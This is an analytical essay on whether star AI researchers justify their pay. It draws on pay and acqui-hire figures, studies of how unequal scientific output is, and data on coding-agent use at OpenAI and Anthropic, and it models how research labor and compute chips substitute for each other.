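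Exit rights determine what a researcher keeps or must repay when she leaves. 宁明亮Seerning writes that some contracts with large signing bonuses require an employee who leaves early to return part of the money, but gives no examples. California, where many of these researchers work, generally doesn't enforce agreements that bar employees from joining competitors, so a lab there has to use unvested stock and repayable bonuses to make leaving expensive.

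Exit penalties don't seem to have held people for long. Tulloch left Meta within a year, and Barret Zoph and Luke Metz each left OpenAI less than a year after returning. Their new employers may have covered whatever they gave up. If so, exit penalties mostly make the next contract more expensive. A lab that pays to keep a researcher from a rival may succeed for only a few months.

Entry-level pay is the best evidence against a simple version of the short-window view. Agents took over coding and other routine work first, so if automation were already making researchers less valuable, junior staff should have been affected first. In China, pay for doctoral interns in core areas has instead risen more than tenfold in two years. A lab that expected to automate research very soon would also have little reason to pay extra for people who may need years to become excellent.

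However, these interns are among the best students in the country, so their pay is weak evidence about ordinary junior staff. The pay also fits the rising-value view if labs are competing for people who will direct agents in a few years.

American figures on the gap between top and entry-level pay are rougher. Epoch AI's ballpark estimates run from about $50,000 a year for a postdoc to more than $30 million for a superstar. Hale's *Anthropic employee wages are now costing the AI giant over $100,000* (2026) reports that Anthropic's average cost per employee has passed $100,000 a month. 新智元's *Anthropic开出2.7亿天价疯抢CS本科生！OpenAI迎史上最惨一周* (2026) relays a claim by the investor Jason Calacanis that a new computer science graduate was offered $40 million in stock over four years. This claim is secondhand and concerns one person. Without comparable figures for earlier years, we can't tell whether the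 gap is growing.

### Why acqui-hire prices are weak evidence

The prices of whole teams look like the most promising evidence, because firms or reporters have disclosed many of them. But these prices rise when rivals compete, as the rivalry view in the table's last row suggests. Google paid about four-fifths as much for Windsurf's leaders and a nonexclusive license as OpenAI had agreed to pay for the entire company. Google may have paid that much because it valued the leaders highly or because it wanted to keep them from OpenAI.

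An acqui-hire price is a poor guide to what a buyer thinks the people are worth. Google paid $2.4 billion and hired about 42 people from Windsurf, which works out to $57 million each. But investors received half the money, so the average for the staff was about $29 million, and the leaders probably got much more than their colleagues.

Other deals are even harder to divide. Microsoft reportedly paid the startup Inflection $620 million for a license and $30 million for a promise not to sue, and hired almost all its staff. Any pay that Microsoft promised the new hires would come on top of the $650 million. At least six recent license-and-hire deals have a combined disclosed value of more than $40 billion, but about half of that comes from Nvidia's $20 billion deal for technology from the chip company Groq, and that deal reveals very little about the price of AI researchers.

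Buyers may also pay to avoid a slow merger review, though that advantage is uncertain because the US Federal Trade Commission announced in January 2026 that it would examine such deals. Even an ordinary acquisition can become hard to reverse once the staff have moved. Fortune (2026) reports that in April 2026 Meta faced an order to unwind its $2 billion purchase of the AI startup Manus, after Manus employees had joined Meta's AI team and early investors had cashed out.

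Character.AI's later history suggests that Google paid mainly for people. The company filed for bankruptcy in October 2026, and Disney made an opening bid of only $20 million for some of its remaining technology licenses, according to 宁明亮Seerning. But AI changes quickly, and the technology may have been worth far more when Google licensed it two years earlier. Investors also received much of Google's $2.7 billion, so even if the technology had been worthless in 2024, one could not tell from the price how much Google valued Noam Shazeer's future research or how many years of it Google expected to use.

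## How much better the best researchers are

Published work is a more direct guide than pay to how much better the best researchers are than their colleagues. People who study science have counted papers and citations for a century and have nearly always found that a few scientists account for much of the total. It is harder to tell how much of this comes from ability, because luck, fame and money also raise a scientist's count.

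### How unequal scientific output is

In 1926 the statistician Alfred Lotka counted how many papers individual chemists and physicists had published. He found that the number of authors with n papers falls with the square of n:

authors with n papers ∝ 1/n²

For every 100 authors with one paper, there are about 25 with two, 11 with three and one with ten. If nobody publishes more than 100 papers, the 6% of authors with at least ten write about 45% of all papers.

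Newer data also show a heavy tail, but a thinner one than Lotka's. *Cumulative Advantage* (Aguinis, O'Boyle and colleagues, 2016) uses 229 datasets on about 625,000 people in research, entertainment, politics, sports and other work. It fits each dataset to a curve in which the number of people with output x is proportional to x^−α, so a larger α means fewer stars. People with twice the output are a quarter as common under Lotka's law, where α is 2, but only a tenth as common when α is 3.36, the average in the 229 datasets.

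Fifty-four of the datasets count researchers' journal articles. The 3,597 computer scientists averaged 1.45 articles each, and the most prolific had 19. Robotics researchers averaged 1.92, and the most prolific had 31. The top researcher in each field published about 13 times the average in computer science and 16 times the average in robotics.

The fitted curves are only approximate. A statistical test firmly rejects the exact curve in 21 of the 54 research fields. The estimate for computer science is exactly 3.50, as are many others, which suggests that the fitting software could not go higher. If so, computer science has fewer stars than the estimate implies.

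### Shockley's eight steps

In 1957, William Shockley, who shared a Nobel Prize for inventing the transistor, offered an explanation for this inequality. He had gathered publication and patent counts from research labs and found that they followed a lognormal distribution, meaning that the logarithm of output follows a bell curve. This shape tends to appear when many separate factors multiply together.

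Shockley suggested that a scientist has to get past eight hurdles to publish a paper. *William Shockley on what makes a person who publishes a lot*, a blog post about his article, lists them:

1. Think of a good problem.
2. Work on it.
3. Recognize a worthwhile result.
4. Decide when to stop and write it up.
5. Write adequately.
6. Make good use of criticism.
7. Submit the paper to a journal.
8. Persist with the changes the journal wants.

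A scientist's output is proportional to her chances of clearing each hurdle, multiplied together. If she is 50% more likely than average to clear each of the eight, she publishes about 26 times as much as the average scientist (1.5^8), even though she isn't extraordinary at any one of them.

The example assumes she is good at all eight skills. If the skills were unrelated, only about one scientist in 256 would be above average at all of them, and far fewer would be 50% above average. The last four skills also have little to do with a frontier lab's unpublished work. Someone who is 50% better at only the first four would get about 5.1 times as much done. If agents did the second of these equally well for everyone, the remaining three would be close to research taste, and her advantage would fall to about 3.4 times. The 50% is only an illustration, so none of these figures measures how unequal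 researchers are, but they show that modest differences in judgment can multiply into a large difference in results.

Shockley also noticed that the best researchers earned only 50% to 100% more than average while producing perhaps ten times as much. He thought labs should take advantage of this by hiring the best people, even at higher salaries. Frontier labs now show the opposite pattern, because competition for superstars can push pay differences far beyond differences in ability.

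### Separating ability from luck

A scientist may have written a famous paper because she is brilliant or because she happened to choose a problem that turned out to matter. In 2016, Sinatra, Wang and colleagues tried to separate these explanations in *Quantifying the evolution of individual scientific impact* by studying 2,887 physicists who had published for at least 20 years. They judged each paper by how many citations it had ten years after publication.

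A physicist's most-cited paper was equally likely to be her first, her last or any in between. Frank Wilczek won a Nobel Prize for his first paper, and John Fenn won one for work he published late in life, after Yale had forced him to retire. Most physicists publish their most-cited paper in the first 20 years of their careers, but only because they publish more papers then.

Sinatra and colleagues explained these records with a simple model:

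citations = Q × p

Here p is the potential of the project, which counts as luck because it varies in the same way for everyone. Q is the physicist's lasting ability to turn projects into highly cited papers. The variance of log p is 0.93 and the variance of log Q is 0.21, so Q explains only about 18% of the variation in how well individual papers do.

Differences in Q are still substantial. A physicist one standard deviation above the middle, ahead of about five-sixths of her peers, gets about 1.6 times as many citations from the same project as a typical physicist. At three standard deviations, which about one physicist in 740 reaches, she gets about four times as many. Luck varies much more, and a project three standard deviations above the middle has 18 times the potential of a typical one.

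Luck averages out over a career. If each paper's luck is independent, the share of the variation in physicists' average records that comes from Q is

share = 0.21 / (0.21 + 0.93/n)

where n is the number of papers. The share is 18% for one paper, 53% for five and 82% for twenty. Suppose a physicist's only paper gets 20 times the typical number of citations. The best guess is that her Q is about 1.7 times the typical value. If she had five papers that averaged 20 times the typical number (on the logarithmic scale), the best guess would be 4.9 times.

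This matters for hiring because some researchers whom labs pursue are young. Matt Deitke was 24 when Meta offered him $250 million. One or two celebrated papers are weak evidence of exceptional ability, though a lab can learn more about a candidate than citations show, for instance by talking to former colleagues.

A long record is much better evidence. Sinatra and colleagues compared the first and second halves of the careers of 823 physicists with at least 50 papers. For 95% of them, Q changed no more than chance would predict. Q also identified Nobel laureates better than total citations or number of papers did. So some physicists get better results than others from similar opportunities, and keep doing so for decades.

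### When a heavy tail is barely a tail

The inequality in a lognormal distribution depends on its variance. With a small variance, the distribution looks almost exactly like an ordinary bell curve, and its top performers are only slightly better than everyone else. The table shows how much the variance matters. The first row uses invented figures, and the others use the physicists' figures.

| What varies | Variance of the logarithm | Three standard deviations above the middle | Share of the total held by the top 1% |
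|---|---|---|---|
| A nearly normal case | 0.01 | 1.3 times the middle | 1.3% |
| Q | 0.21 | 4 times | 3.1% |
| Q times number of papers | 0.72 | 13 times | 7.0% |
| Citations to a single paper | 1.14 | 25 times | 10.4% |

Differences in Q alone would give the best 1% of physicists only about 3% of total citations, compared with 1% if everyone were equal. The physicists' actual citations are very unequal, but most of the heavy tail in citations to single papers comes from luck.

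The third row also counts how many papers each physicist published, since someone who does more work of the same quality contributes more. That raises the gap from 4 times to 13 times. But the number of papers depends on funding, students and collaborators as well as the physicist's own energy. In a frontier lab, output would depend partly on how many chips and agents a researcher had, so the second row is probably the better guide to how much judgment varies.

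This sample excludes people who left physics early, so Q could range more widely among all physicists. But frontier labs also select their staff heavily, so physicists who lasted 20 years may be a reasonable comparison.

### Head starts and fame

Even a difference in results that lasts for decades might come from something other than ability. Aguinis and colleagues emphasize cumulative advantage, in which a small early lead brings opportunities that enlarge it. Their example is an American football receiver whose past success makes the quarterback throw to him more often, so he catches more passes even if he gets no better at catching.

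Compute could have the same effect on AI researchers. Suppose two equally good researchers start with equal compute budgets, and one has an early success by luck. If her lab then increases her budget 15% a year faster than the other's, after ten years she will have four times as much compute and probably a better record.

Aguinis and colleagues found more stars in jobs where past success makes the next success easier and in jobs with more autonomy. They found fewer where something limits how much one person can produce. The correlations between these conditions and the thickness of the tail were modest, between 0.2 and 0.3 in size. They don't distinguish the effect of head starts from that of ability, because the same conditions would let an abler person pull further ahead.

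The physicists' records give some reason to doubt that fame explains most of the gap. If a famous paper brought better students, more money and more attention, the papers after it should do better than those before it, but Sinatra and colleagues found no such difference.

Q could still reflect advantages a scientist had from the start. In Northeastern University's *New study*, a news report on the research, Sinatra warns that Q measures how the scientific community perceives someone's output, not the scientist's quality. She says it may reflect where a person studied and worked, or even their gender. Citations can also exaggerate small differences in quality, because authors tend to cite the best-known paper on a method even when another is nearly as good. Both problems suggest that the fourfold gap in Q overstates differences in ability.

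### What happens when a star dies

Sudden deaths are better evidence of what would have happened without a researcher than citations, which show who gets credit. *Superstar Extinction* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang, 2008) started with 10,349 elite life scientists, roughly the top 5% of the field, and identified 112 who had died suddenly and unexpectedly at 67 or younger while still active in research. On average, these scientists had published 139 papers and had 47 coauthors on medical school faculties.

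One study followed 5,267 pairs of star scientists and coauthors in which the star had died. It compared each coauthor with a similar scientist whose own star collaborator was still alive. After the star's death, coauthors' quality-adjusted output fell by 5% to 8% and did not recover.

After the star's death, each coauthor's output fell only slightly, but across 47 coauthors the combined loss was about equal to the entire output of two to four of them, in addition to the loss of the star's own work.

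The pattern of losses suggests that coauthors mainly missed the star's ideas. Output fell more among coauthors who worked on topics similar to the star's. It did not fall significantly more among recent or close collaborators, who would have suffered most if the main loss were the star's help with the work. Coauthors of stars with good connections to the main US funder of medical research did no worse than others, so losing the star's influence over funding doesn't seem to explain the decline either.

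But *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, a later study of 452 star scientists' deaths by Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, looked at whole subfields as well as coauthors. Collaborators published much less in the subfield after the star died, but scientists who had never worked with the star published 8.6% more articles there. The additional articles were disproportionately likely to be highly cited, and many of their authors were new to the subfield.

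A star can therefore be hard for her collaborators to replace even if her field progresses well without her. Some of the newcomers may have had good ideas that were hard to pursue while she dominated the subject. A frontier lab could hold back good ideas in the same way if it gives most of its experiment compute to a few famous researchers. The comparison is loose because newcomers to a subfield of biology can bring their own funding, while a researcher at a lab has to persuade someone to give her compute.

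### Jason Wei's argument about a researcher's best work

AI researchers may be better judged by their best work than by their average. Jason Wei, who has worked on AI at Google and OpenAI, argues in *AI research is a max-performance domain* that only the best five works of a career count. A researcher can have tens of failed projects a year and still succeed if they produce something seminal every few years, such as the best model, a new paradigm or a widely used benchmark. Wei says he knows a top AI researcher who probably couldn't pass a basic coding interview.

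This conflicts with Shockley's account, in which being very bad at one step ruins the whole result, unless colleagues can do the steps at which a researcher is weak. A physicist in a small group may have to write her own papers, but a frontier lab can assign a team of engineers to someone who has superb ideas but codes poorly, and AI agents make it even easier to cover such weaknesses.

Wei's argument explains why a lab might tolerate many failures, but it doesn't imply a larger gap in ability. In the physicists' model, someone with four times the Q gets four times as much from every project, including her best one. Luck matters more, though, when you look only at the best work. If two researchers are equally able but one does 100 projects and the other does 20, the first one's best result would typically be nearly twice as good.

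It also makes researchers harder to evaluate. If only five works in a career count, a lab deciding whether to hire someone in her twenties may have just one or two to judge her by. Wei thinks interviews are especially useless in AI research, because they penalize small gaps in knowledge and miss exceptional strengths.

### The AI Futures Project's estimate of research taste

No one has published a study of researchers inside frontier labs like the one on physicists. The nearest thing is a number in a forecasting model described in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) by the AI Futures Project, which also wrote the scenario *AI 2027*.

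The model puts the research taste of a top human researcher at 3.7 times that of the median one. It treats the top researcher as about three standard deviations above the median, and it assumes that taste grows by the same factor with each standard deviation s:

taste = 3.7^(s/3)

Each standard deviation therefore multiplies taste by about 1.55. The formula would make a mind nine standard deviations above the median about 50 times as good, but the developers treat it as a good approximation only around the human range and add limits that slow the growth.

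They surveyed 12 people to check the shape of the curve. From the answers, they compared how much taste grows per standard deviation between the 90th percentile and the top with its growth per standard deviation between the median and the top. A ratio of 1 would mean that each standard deviation multiplies taste by the same amount. The median ratio was 1.01 if the researchers came from a population of 1,000, and 0.95 if the population was 100.

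This is very weak evidence, and the developers advise taking it with a huge grain of salt. With 12 answers, a 95% confidence interval for the median runs from the third-lowest answer to the third-highest. More respondents would narrow the interval, but the main problem is that they would still be guessing. They have presumably never seen researchers of different ability work with identical compute, so their impressions come from the same records that luck, fame and large budgets distort.

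The model also averages researchers' taste to get a single figure for the lab. If the best 0.3% of researchers have 3.7 times the median taste, replacing them with median researchers would lower the lab's average by less than 1%. One reader objected that the best people add far more because they set the direction for everyone else. The developers agreed that the average was too simple and said they had meant to change it. The influence of the best researchers thus matters at least as much as their ability, because if the best few chose every large experiment, the lab might learn 3.7 times as much as it would with median researchers in charge.

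*On the Possibility of a Tastularity* estimates that the very best researchers are "maybe an order of magnitude" ahead of those at the 90th percentile, but it gives no data for this and acknowledges that the gap depends on the field. In the AI Futures model, the same gap is only about 2.3 times.

### Teamwork and unpublished research

In *Why Sky-High Pay for AI Researchers Is Bad for the Future* (*Nature*, 2026), Sanders and Schneier reject the idea that a few individuals account for most progress. They think the high pay of star researchers comes from the software industry's legend of the "10x engineer", who supposedly has ten times the impact of other engineers. They see science as a team effort and think money does more good when it goes to strong institutions.

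Sanders and Schneier cite work by Larivière and colleagues, who found that among papers published between 1900 and 2011, those by larger collaborations had more impact than those by smaller ones, even excluding self-citations. Highly cited scientists also tend to have done their most influential work with many coauthors, and Nobel laureates' teams have grown over time. Sanders and Schneier point to the detection of gravitational waves, gene editing and Google DeepMind's AlphaFold as achievements of teams of dozens to thousands of people.

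This is a good reason not to give one person credit for everything a team did, but it is much weaker evidence that team members are interchangeable. A team of 100 may need all 100 and still depend heavily on the two or three who chose the approach. Large teams also tend to have more money and to work on problems that already look important, so their papers might have more impact even if size itself made no difference. And Anthropic evidently thinks individuals matter to teams like AlphaFold's, since it hired John Jumper away from Google.

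Sanders and Schneier are mainly advising universities, and want them to spread pay more evenly and raise junior researchers' stipends. That could be good advice even if the best researchers are many times better than average, because a university wants to train people and keep knowledge public, while a frontier lab mainly wants to stay ahead of its rivals.

Teamwork makes it harder to measure individuals. Sinatra and colleagues tried dividing the credit for each paper among its authors, and their model still worked, though with slightly different parameters. Leaving out individual collaborators also did not change Q much. Those checks are reassuring for physics, but a paper on a frontier AI model can have hundreds of authors, and outsiders have no way to tell who made the important decisions.

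Much of the work isn't public. Akcigit and colleagues found that AI researchers who move to industry publish less, and frontier labs often keep their most valuable results secret. A researcher's public record may not show that she saved her employer $100 million by stopping a bad training run. Citations could therefore miss some of the best researchers and make others look better than they are. The labs have better information, because their internal logs record who proposed each experiment and how it turned out, but they haven't published any analysis of it.

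### How large a gap the evidence supports

Each standard deviation multiplies Q by 1.58 in the physicists' records and taste by 1.55 in the AI Futures model. The similarity may be a coincidence, since the first number comes from citations in physics and the second is partly a guess about AI. Still, a fourfold gap between the best researchers and typical ones is roughly the most reasonable estimate now available, though the true figure could easily be twofold or tenfold.

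To tell whether elite researchers are decisive, we need to compare them with the next-best people a lab could hire. The table does this for an imaginary pool of 1,000 researchers. The middle column uses the AI Futures factor of 1.55 per standard deviation. The right-hand column uses a factor of about 3.3 per standard deviation, based on the guess that the very best researchers are ten times as good as those at the 90th percentile.

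| Comparison | Factor of 1.55 | Factor of 3.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Best researcher and median researcher | 4.1 times | 46 times |
| Best researcher and second best | 1.13 times | 1.4 times |
| Average of the best 50 and average of the next 50 | 1.3 times | 2.1 times |

The right-hand column is hard to believe, because nothing in the physicists' records suggests that anyone is 46 times as good as a typical colleague. For it to be right, ability would have to vary much more in AI than in physics. That is possible, since AI is a younger field with fewer established methods, but there is no direct evidence for it.

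In the middle column, the best 50 researchers are about 30% better than the next 50. If research taste works like additional compute, the equation Tadepalli uses implies that a lab where the best 50 chose all the experiments would progress about 13% faster than a lab where the next 50 did. It would be nearly seven weeks ahead after a year and about three months ahead after two. The right-hand column gives a lead of about 20 weeks after one year.

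A three-month lead after two years would probably be visible in the labs' models, so the best researchers as a group may well be decisive, though not by a wide margin. The lead would be smaller if these researchers controlled only some of the experiments, or if the other lab could copy their results.

The case for any single researcher is much weaker. The superstar in Epoch AI's imaginary lab has a 50% edge over very good researchers. With a factor of 1.55, that is roughly the gap between the best of 1,000 researchers and the eleventh best. The best researcher's edge over the second best is only about 13%. Even if she chose every experiment at her lab, her edge would put the lab only about three weeks ahead after a year. A lab would also have trouble telling from the two researchers' records which was better.

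## How much research work agents do and what limits the rest

Those leads matter only to the extent that a lab's progress depends on who chooses its experiments. The lab also needs working code for each experiment and enough chips to run it. Agents now write much of the code, but a lab that is short of chips will be held back even if it has the best researchers and agents.

### What OpenAI measured in 2026

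Agents in OpenAI's research organization already run for more hours than people there work. In mid-August 2026, the organization used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, up from less than one before June. An agent-workday is eight hours of running time, so this is about 25 agent-hours per human workday, or roughly one agent running around the clock for each researcher. The figure doesn't measure how much work agents get done, since an agent might write in ten minutes what takes an engineer a day, or run all night on the wrong bug.

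Agent use varies widely among researchers. At the prices OpenAI charges customers, the median researcher used more than $600 of agent time a day in August, and a researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000. OpenAI updated its measurements in November, and EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives October figures of $2,400 for the median and $23,000 for the 90th percentile. Over 250 working days, $23,000 a day is about $5.8 million, nearly four times the $1.5 million in stock that the average OpenAI employee reportedly received in 2025. OpenAI's own cost is presumably lower than its list prices.

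Emberson, in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, estimates the doubling time by fitting a trend to recent growth in use. OpenAI warns that some of this growth may come from researchers switching to more expensive models or from changes in how the agents work.

The agents also succeed more often. In October they completed 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks without human help, compared with 23% in March. The rate for four-to-eight-hour tasks rose from 13% to 35%. Earlier in the year, most successes on these longer tasks had still needed human help. OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed which tasks they assign. Choosing tasks better suited to agents would raise the success rate even if the agents hadn't improved, while assigning harder tasks as the agents improved would make the figures understate the improvement.

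Besides writing code, the agents were giving more technical help and monitoring more runs by August, though they still did very little high-level planning. Attendance fell at several teams' office hours for researchers with broken experiments, and one team stopped holding them. This matters because a researcher who is waiting for help can't test her next idea. In August, OpenAI ran more experiments per active experimenter than in any month since it began counting in January 2025. Its supply of chips had also grown a lot over that period, so the agents can't account for the whole increase.

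### What Anthropic reports about its own staff

As of May 2026, Anthropic's model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase, up from the low single digits before February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code a day as in 2024. Elsewhere in its article, Anthropic uses 2021 to 2025 as the baseline for the eightfold figure, which would make the increase somewhat larger, since output was already rising in 2025.

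Anthropic thinks the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it counts lines of code and ignores their quality. Some of the code also does work that nobody would have done otherwise. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand, a job that the supervising engineer thought would have taken a person four years. Such fixes are useful to customers but may do little to help build the next model.

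In March 2026, Anthropic asked 130 people on its research teams how much more they produced with Mythos Preview, then a new model, than they would without AI. The median answer was about four times as much. Anthropic expects the true figure to be somewhat lower, partly because METR has found that developers can overestimate how much AI helps them. METR (2026) also criticized the sample size, coarse questions and framing of a staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report, and thought the survey provided little evidence about risk.

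OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents, a question that is harder to answer with a flattering guess. The median researcher would give up 40% of the team's headcount, or 30% of its compute. If 60% of a team with agents can do as much as the whole team without them, agents multiply each person's labor by 1/0.6, or about 1.7. Before the Mythos announcement, an outside estimate in *My picture of the present in AI* similarly put the speedup in research engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic at about 1.6.

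A multiple of 1.7 is far below four, but the surveys cover different companies and months. People may also hesitate to trade away their colleagues, even hypothetically, which would make the agents look less valuable than they are. Still, asking people what they would give up seems to produce a more trustworthy estimate than asking how productive they feel.

At Anthropic, human code review became a bottleneck as agents wrote more code. Staff also now come up with far more ideas and projects than the company can pursue, so someone has to choose among them.

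### Whether the heaviest users are pulling ahead

Agent use differs widely among researchers, which might be an early sign that automation makes the best researchers even better relative to their colleagues. But the gap has no clear trend. A researcher at the 90th percentile used agents about 12 times as much as the median researcher in August, 8 times as much in September and 10 times as much in October. From August to October, the median quadrupled while the 90th percentile slightly more than tripled, which looks more like late adopters catching up, though three months are too few to be sure.

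The people being compared also have different jobs. OpenAI counts everyone in its research organization as a researcher, including managers and people who build infrastructure. Someone rewriting the software for a cluster has far more work to give agents than someone deciding what the lab should try next, so an elite researcher could easily be a light user of agents.

Finished work would be better evidence than spending. Epoch AI examined contributions to the public code of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and had three frontier models estimate how long each change would take an experienced engineer working without AI. By those estimates, a contributor produced more than 24 hours' worth of work on a small but growing fraction of days. But Epoch AI counted days rather than people, and an engineer may have one such day followed by several ordinary ones. The work is also software engineering, so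 it is weak evidence about anyone's research taste.

To show that the gap between researchers is widening, a lab would have to follow the same people before and after they got agents and check whether those already ahead gained most. OpenAI's figures don't connect agent use with research results. For now, uneven adoption and different jobs explain the skew well enough.

### Why agents' gains run out

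Spending ten times as much on agents is also unlikely to produce ten times the results. In the apple-picking model, undiscovered ideas are apples on a tree and agents can reach only the lower ones, so an agent that has already picked its share finds little on a second pass. Cunningham and Shetty estimate very roughly that agents in March 2026 could improve a well-studied algorithm as much as a professional would in a week (about a month, in another passage), but running the same agent twice doesn't double that improvement.

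In the apple-picking model, a new generation of agents produces a jump in progress. The agents quickly make the improvements that have come within reach, and progress then returns to the pace that people set. If new agents arrive every few months, the jumps blur together and look like steady acceleration from outside. Most models of automated research instead imply a lasting acceleration, because they treat AI as something that makes researchers permanently faster or as a supply of extra researchers.

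A public contest to train a small language model, GPT-2, as quickly as possible shows the difference between improvements that are hard to find and those that are easy to find. Since May 2024, contestants have cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.4 minutes in 77 steps. One human contribution, a training algorithm called Muon, cut the time by 21%, and developers later used it to train much larger models. Two improvements made with the help of AI systems cut the time by about 1.2% and 0.9%. Matching Muon's effect would take about 23 improvements of 1% each.

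Agents do well when they can test ideas quickly and at low cost. In March 2026, Andrej Karpathy had an agent improve the training of a small model, using one chip and runs of about five minutes. Over two days it tried about 700 changes and found about 20 that worked, which together gave an 11% improvement. Karpathy hadn't found these changes himself, although he didn't consider them groundbreaking. Cunningham and Shetty expect full-scale pretraining to be much harder for agents, because each test is so slow and expensive.

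An agent's apparent skill therefore depends heavily on where it starts. Anthropic regularly asks its models to speed up code that trains a small AI model. The average speedup rose from about 3 times in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4 times. Anthropic warns that the speedup depends on how much room the original code leaves for improvement. The same agent would gain far less on code that experts had already spent years optimizing.

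These examples are from April 2026 or earlier, and agents are surely more capable now. OpenAI's agents doubled their unaided success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks between March and October.

If two labs have equally good agents, both will find the improvements those agents can reach, so a lead has to come from ideas the agents can't reach. Cunningham and Shetty also mention that a human discovery can open up new work for agents, though they leave this out of their equations. Suppose a researcher finds a method that makes training 20% more efficient, and agents then find ten further improvements of 1% that only work with it. Together they make training about 33% more efficient (1.20 × 1.01^10). In that case, better agents would make the discovery more valuable, which the basic model rules out.

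### What happens when labor grows and compute does not

The apple-picking model leaves out chips. Economists use the elasticity of substitution, σ, to measure how easily one input can replace another. If compute becomes 1% more expensive relative to labor, a lab that minimizes its costs raises its ratio of labor to compute by σ percent. When σ is low, extra researchers and agents can't make up for a shortage of chips.

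A standard formula shows what this does to research:

progress = (½ × L^((σ−1)/σ) + ½ × C^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

L is research labor, including work done by agents, and C is experiment compute. Both start at 1, and the weights of ½ make them matter equally at the start. When σ is 1, the formula becomes √(L × C), and when σ is 0, progress equals whichever input is smaller.

Suppose agents increase labor a hundredfold while compute stays the same. The last two columns show how much a lab gains from a researcher who makes every experiment 50% more productive, such as the superstar who gets three insights where others get two.

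| σ | Progress with 100 times the labor | Gain from 50% better experiments before agents | The same gain after agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 20% | 49% |
| 1 | 10 | 22% | 22% |
| 2 | 30 | 24% | 4% |
| Unlimited | 50.5 | 25% | 0.5% |

At a σ of 0.5, a hundred times the labor almost doubles progress, and no amount of labor would fully double it. This is the bottleneck calculation from the rising-value view, with chips as the slow step. Another hundred agents would add about 0.5%, while the superstar would add 49% because she gets more out of the scarce chips. She can raise progress from 2 to about 3, but going further would take more chips.

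At a σ of 2, labor largely replaces compute. Progress rises thirtyfold, and the superstar adds only 4%, because a lab with so many agents can work around a poor choice of experiments. Her absolute contribution is still about five times as large as before, which could support higher pay. But her lab's lead over a rival with the same agents depends on her percentage contribution, which has shrunk. So automation makes the best researchers more decisive when σ is below 1 and less decisive when it is above 1, at least while agents are worse than those researchers at choosing experiments.

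### Estimates from Anthropic's acceleration

Recent calculations mostly assume a value for σ. Tadepalli uses an equation with exponents of 0.55 for labor and 0.45 for compute, which makes σ equal 1 by construction. A hundred times the labor then gives 12.6 times the progress. Jones's estimate for the typical scientific field corresponds to a σ of 0.5, but it concerns tasks across science rather than labor and chips at an AI lab.

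OpenAI's survey provides a rough check on the exponents. If losing 30% of compute hurts as much as losing 40% of headcount, the exponents should be about 0.59 for compute and 0.41 for labor. The researchers apparently give compute more weight than Tadepalli's equation does. But we can't estimate σ from the survey, because losses of 30% or 40% are small compared with a hundredfold increase.

The largest change with public evidence took place at Anthropic. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) discusses an assessment by Cotra's colleagues at METR, who had unusually deep access to the company. They found that its models' capabilities improved about twice as fast in the year to October 2026 as in the year before, and that AI was probably most of the reason the faster pace continued. Most of the evidence they considered most informative is redacted.

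Cotra estimates that this would take perhaps ten times as much labor. Capabilities depend on training compute as well as algorithms, so if all the acceleration came from algorithms, they would have to improve two to three times as fast. She assumes that labor and experiment compute matter equally and that σ is 1, which means that labor would have to grow by the square of that speedup, or four to nine times. Her estimate is higher still because good ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Anthropic's staff informally estimate that it would take twelve times as much labor.

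This would be strong evidence against a very low σ. At 0.5, with equal weights, labor alone could never speed up research more than twofold. But the inference holds only if compute did not also grow faster. Tadepalli argues that a lab whose researchers became faster would have good reason to buy more chips. By his calculation, accounting for those chips reduces AI's share of the acceleration from METR's 80% to less than half. With his exponents, making research 2.5 times as fast takes 5.3 times the labor if compute stays on its old path, but only 2.5 times the labor if compute also grows 2.5-fold.

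The share depends on what one counts. If Anthropic bought the chips only because agents had made its researchers faster, the agents deserve some credit for the chips' contribution. But Tadepalli's objection undermines any estimate of σ from the acceleration. When labor and compute grow together, progress rises in proportion whatever σ is, so the acceleration can't show what labor would have done alone.

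The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, doubts that agents caused the acceleration at all. OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models. Coding agents were still poor then. Anthropic's models show a similar change only in late 2025, perhaps because Anthropic got the same benefit from large-scale reinforcement learning a year later. If agents had caused a separate doubling, one might expect OpenAI to have sped up twice by now, but the public data show only one speedup for each lab. METR's redacted evidence may settle the question, but outsiders can't check it.

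I would not be surprised by a σ on either side of 1.

 The public evidence is compatible with both, because labs have historically added people and chips together.

### Why scarce chips make a good choice matter

Kaplan wrote in December 2026 that algorithmic progress has been the main source of growth in model capabilities in recent years. Anthropic used fewer than 10^26 operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, though the largest models may have used more. Public estimates of the models' training compute have typically been too high. backslashN (2026) reports in *backslashN's Shortform* that Anthropic confirmed the 10^26 figure includes reinforcement learning.

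If two labs each train a model with 10^26 operations and one has algorithms that are three times as efficient, its model will be about as good as one the other lab could train with 3 × 10^26. This supports the view that ideas decide which lab leads. But Kaplan also calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Both can be true because a lab needs chips to discover better algorithms as well as to train the final model. We therefore can't tell from Kaplan's statement how much of the progress came from people, agents or chips.

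Judgment matters much more when tests are expensive. Karpathy's 700 trials cost little on one chip, but at the $14 million that 智能涌现 reports for a full experiment on a large model, 700 trials would cost $9.8 billion. A researcher who could find the same 20 improvements in 100 trials would save $8.4 billion. This is only an illustration, because no lab would test every small change at full scale.

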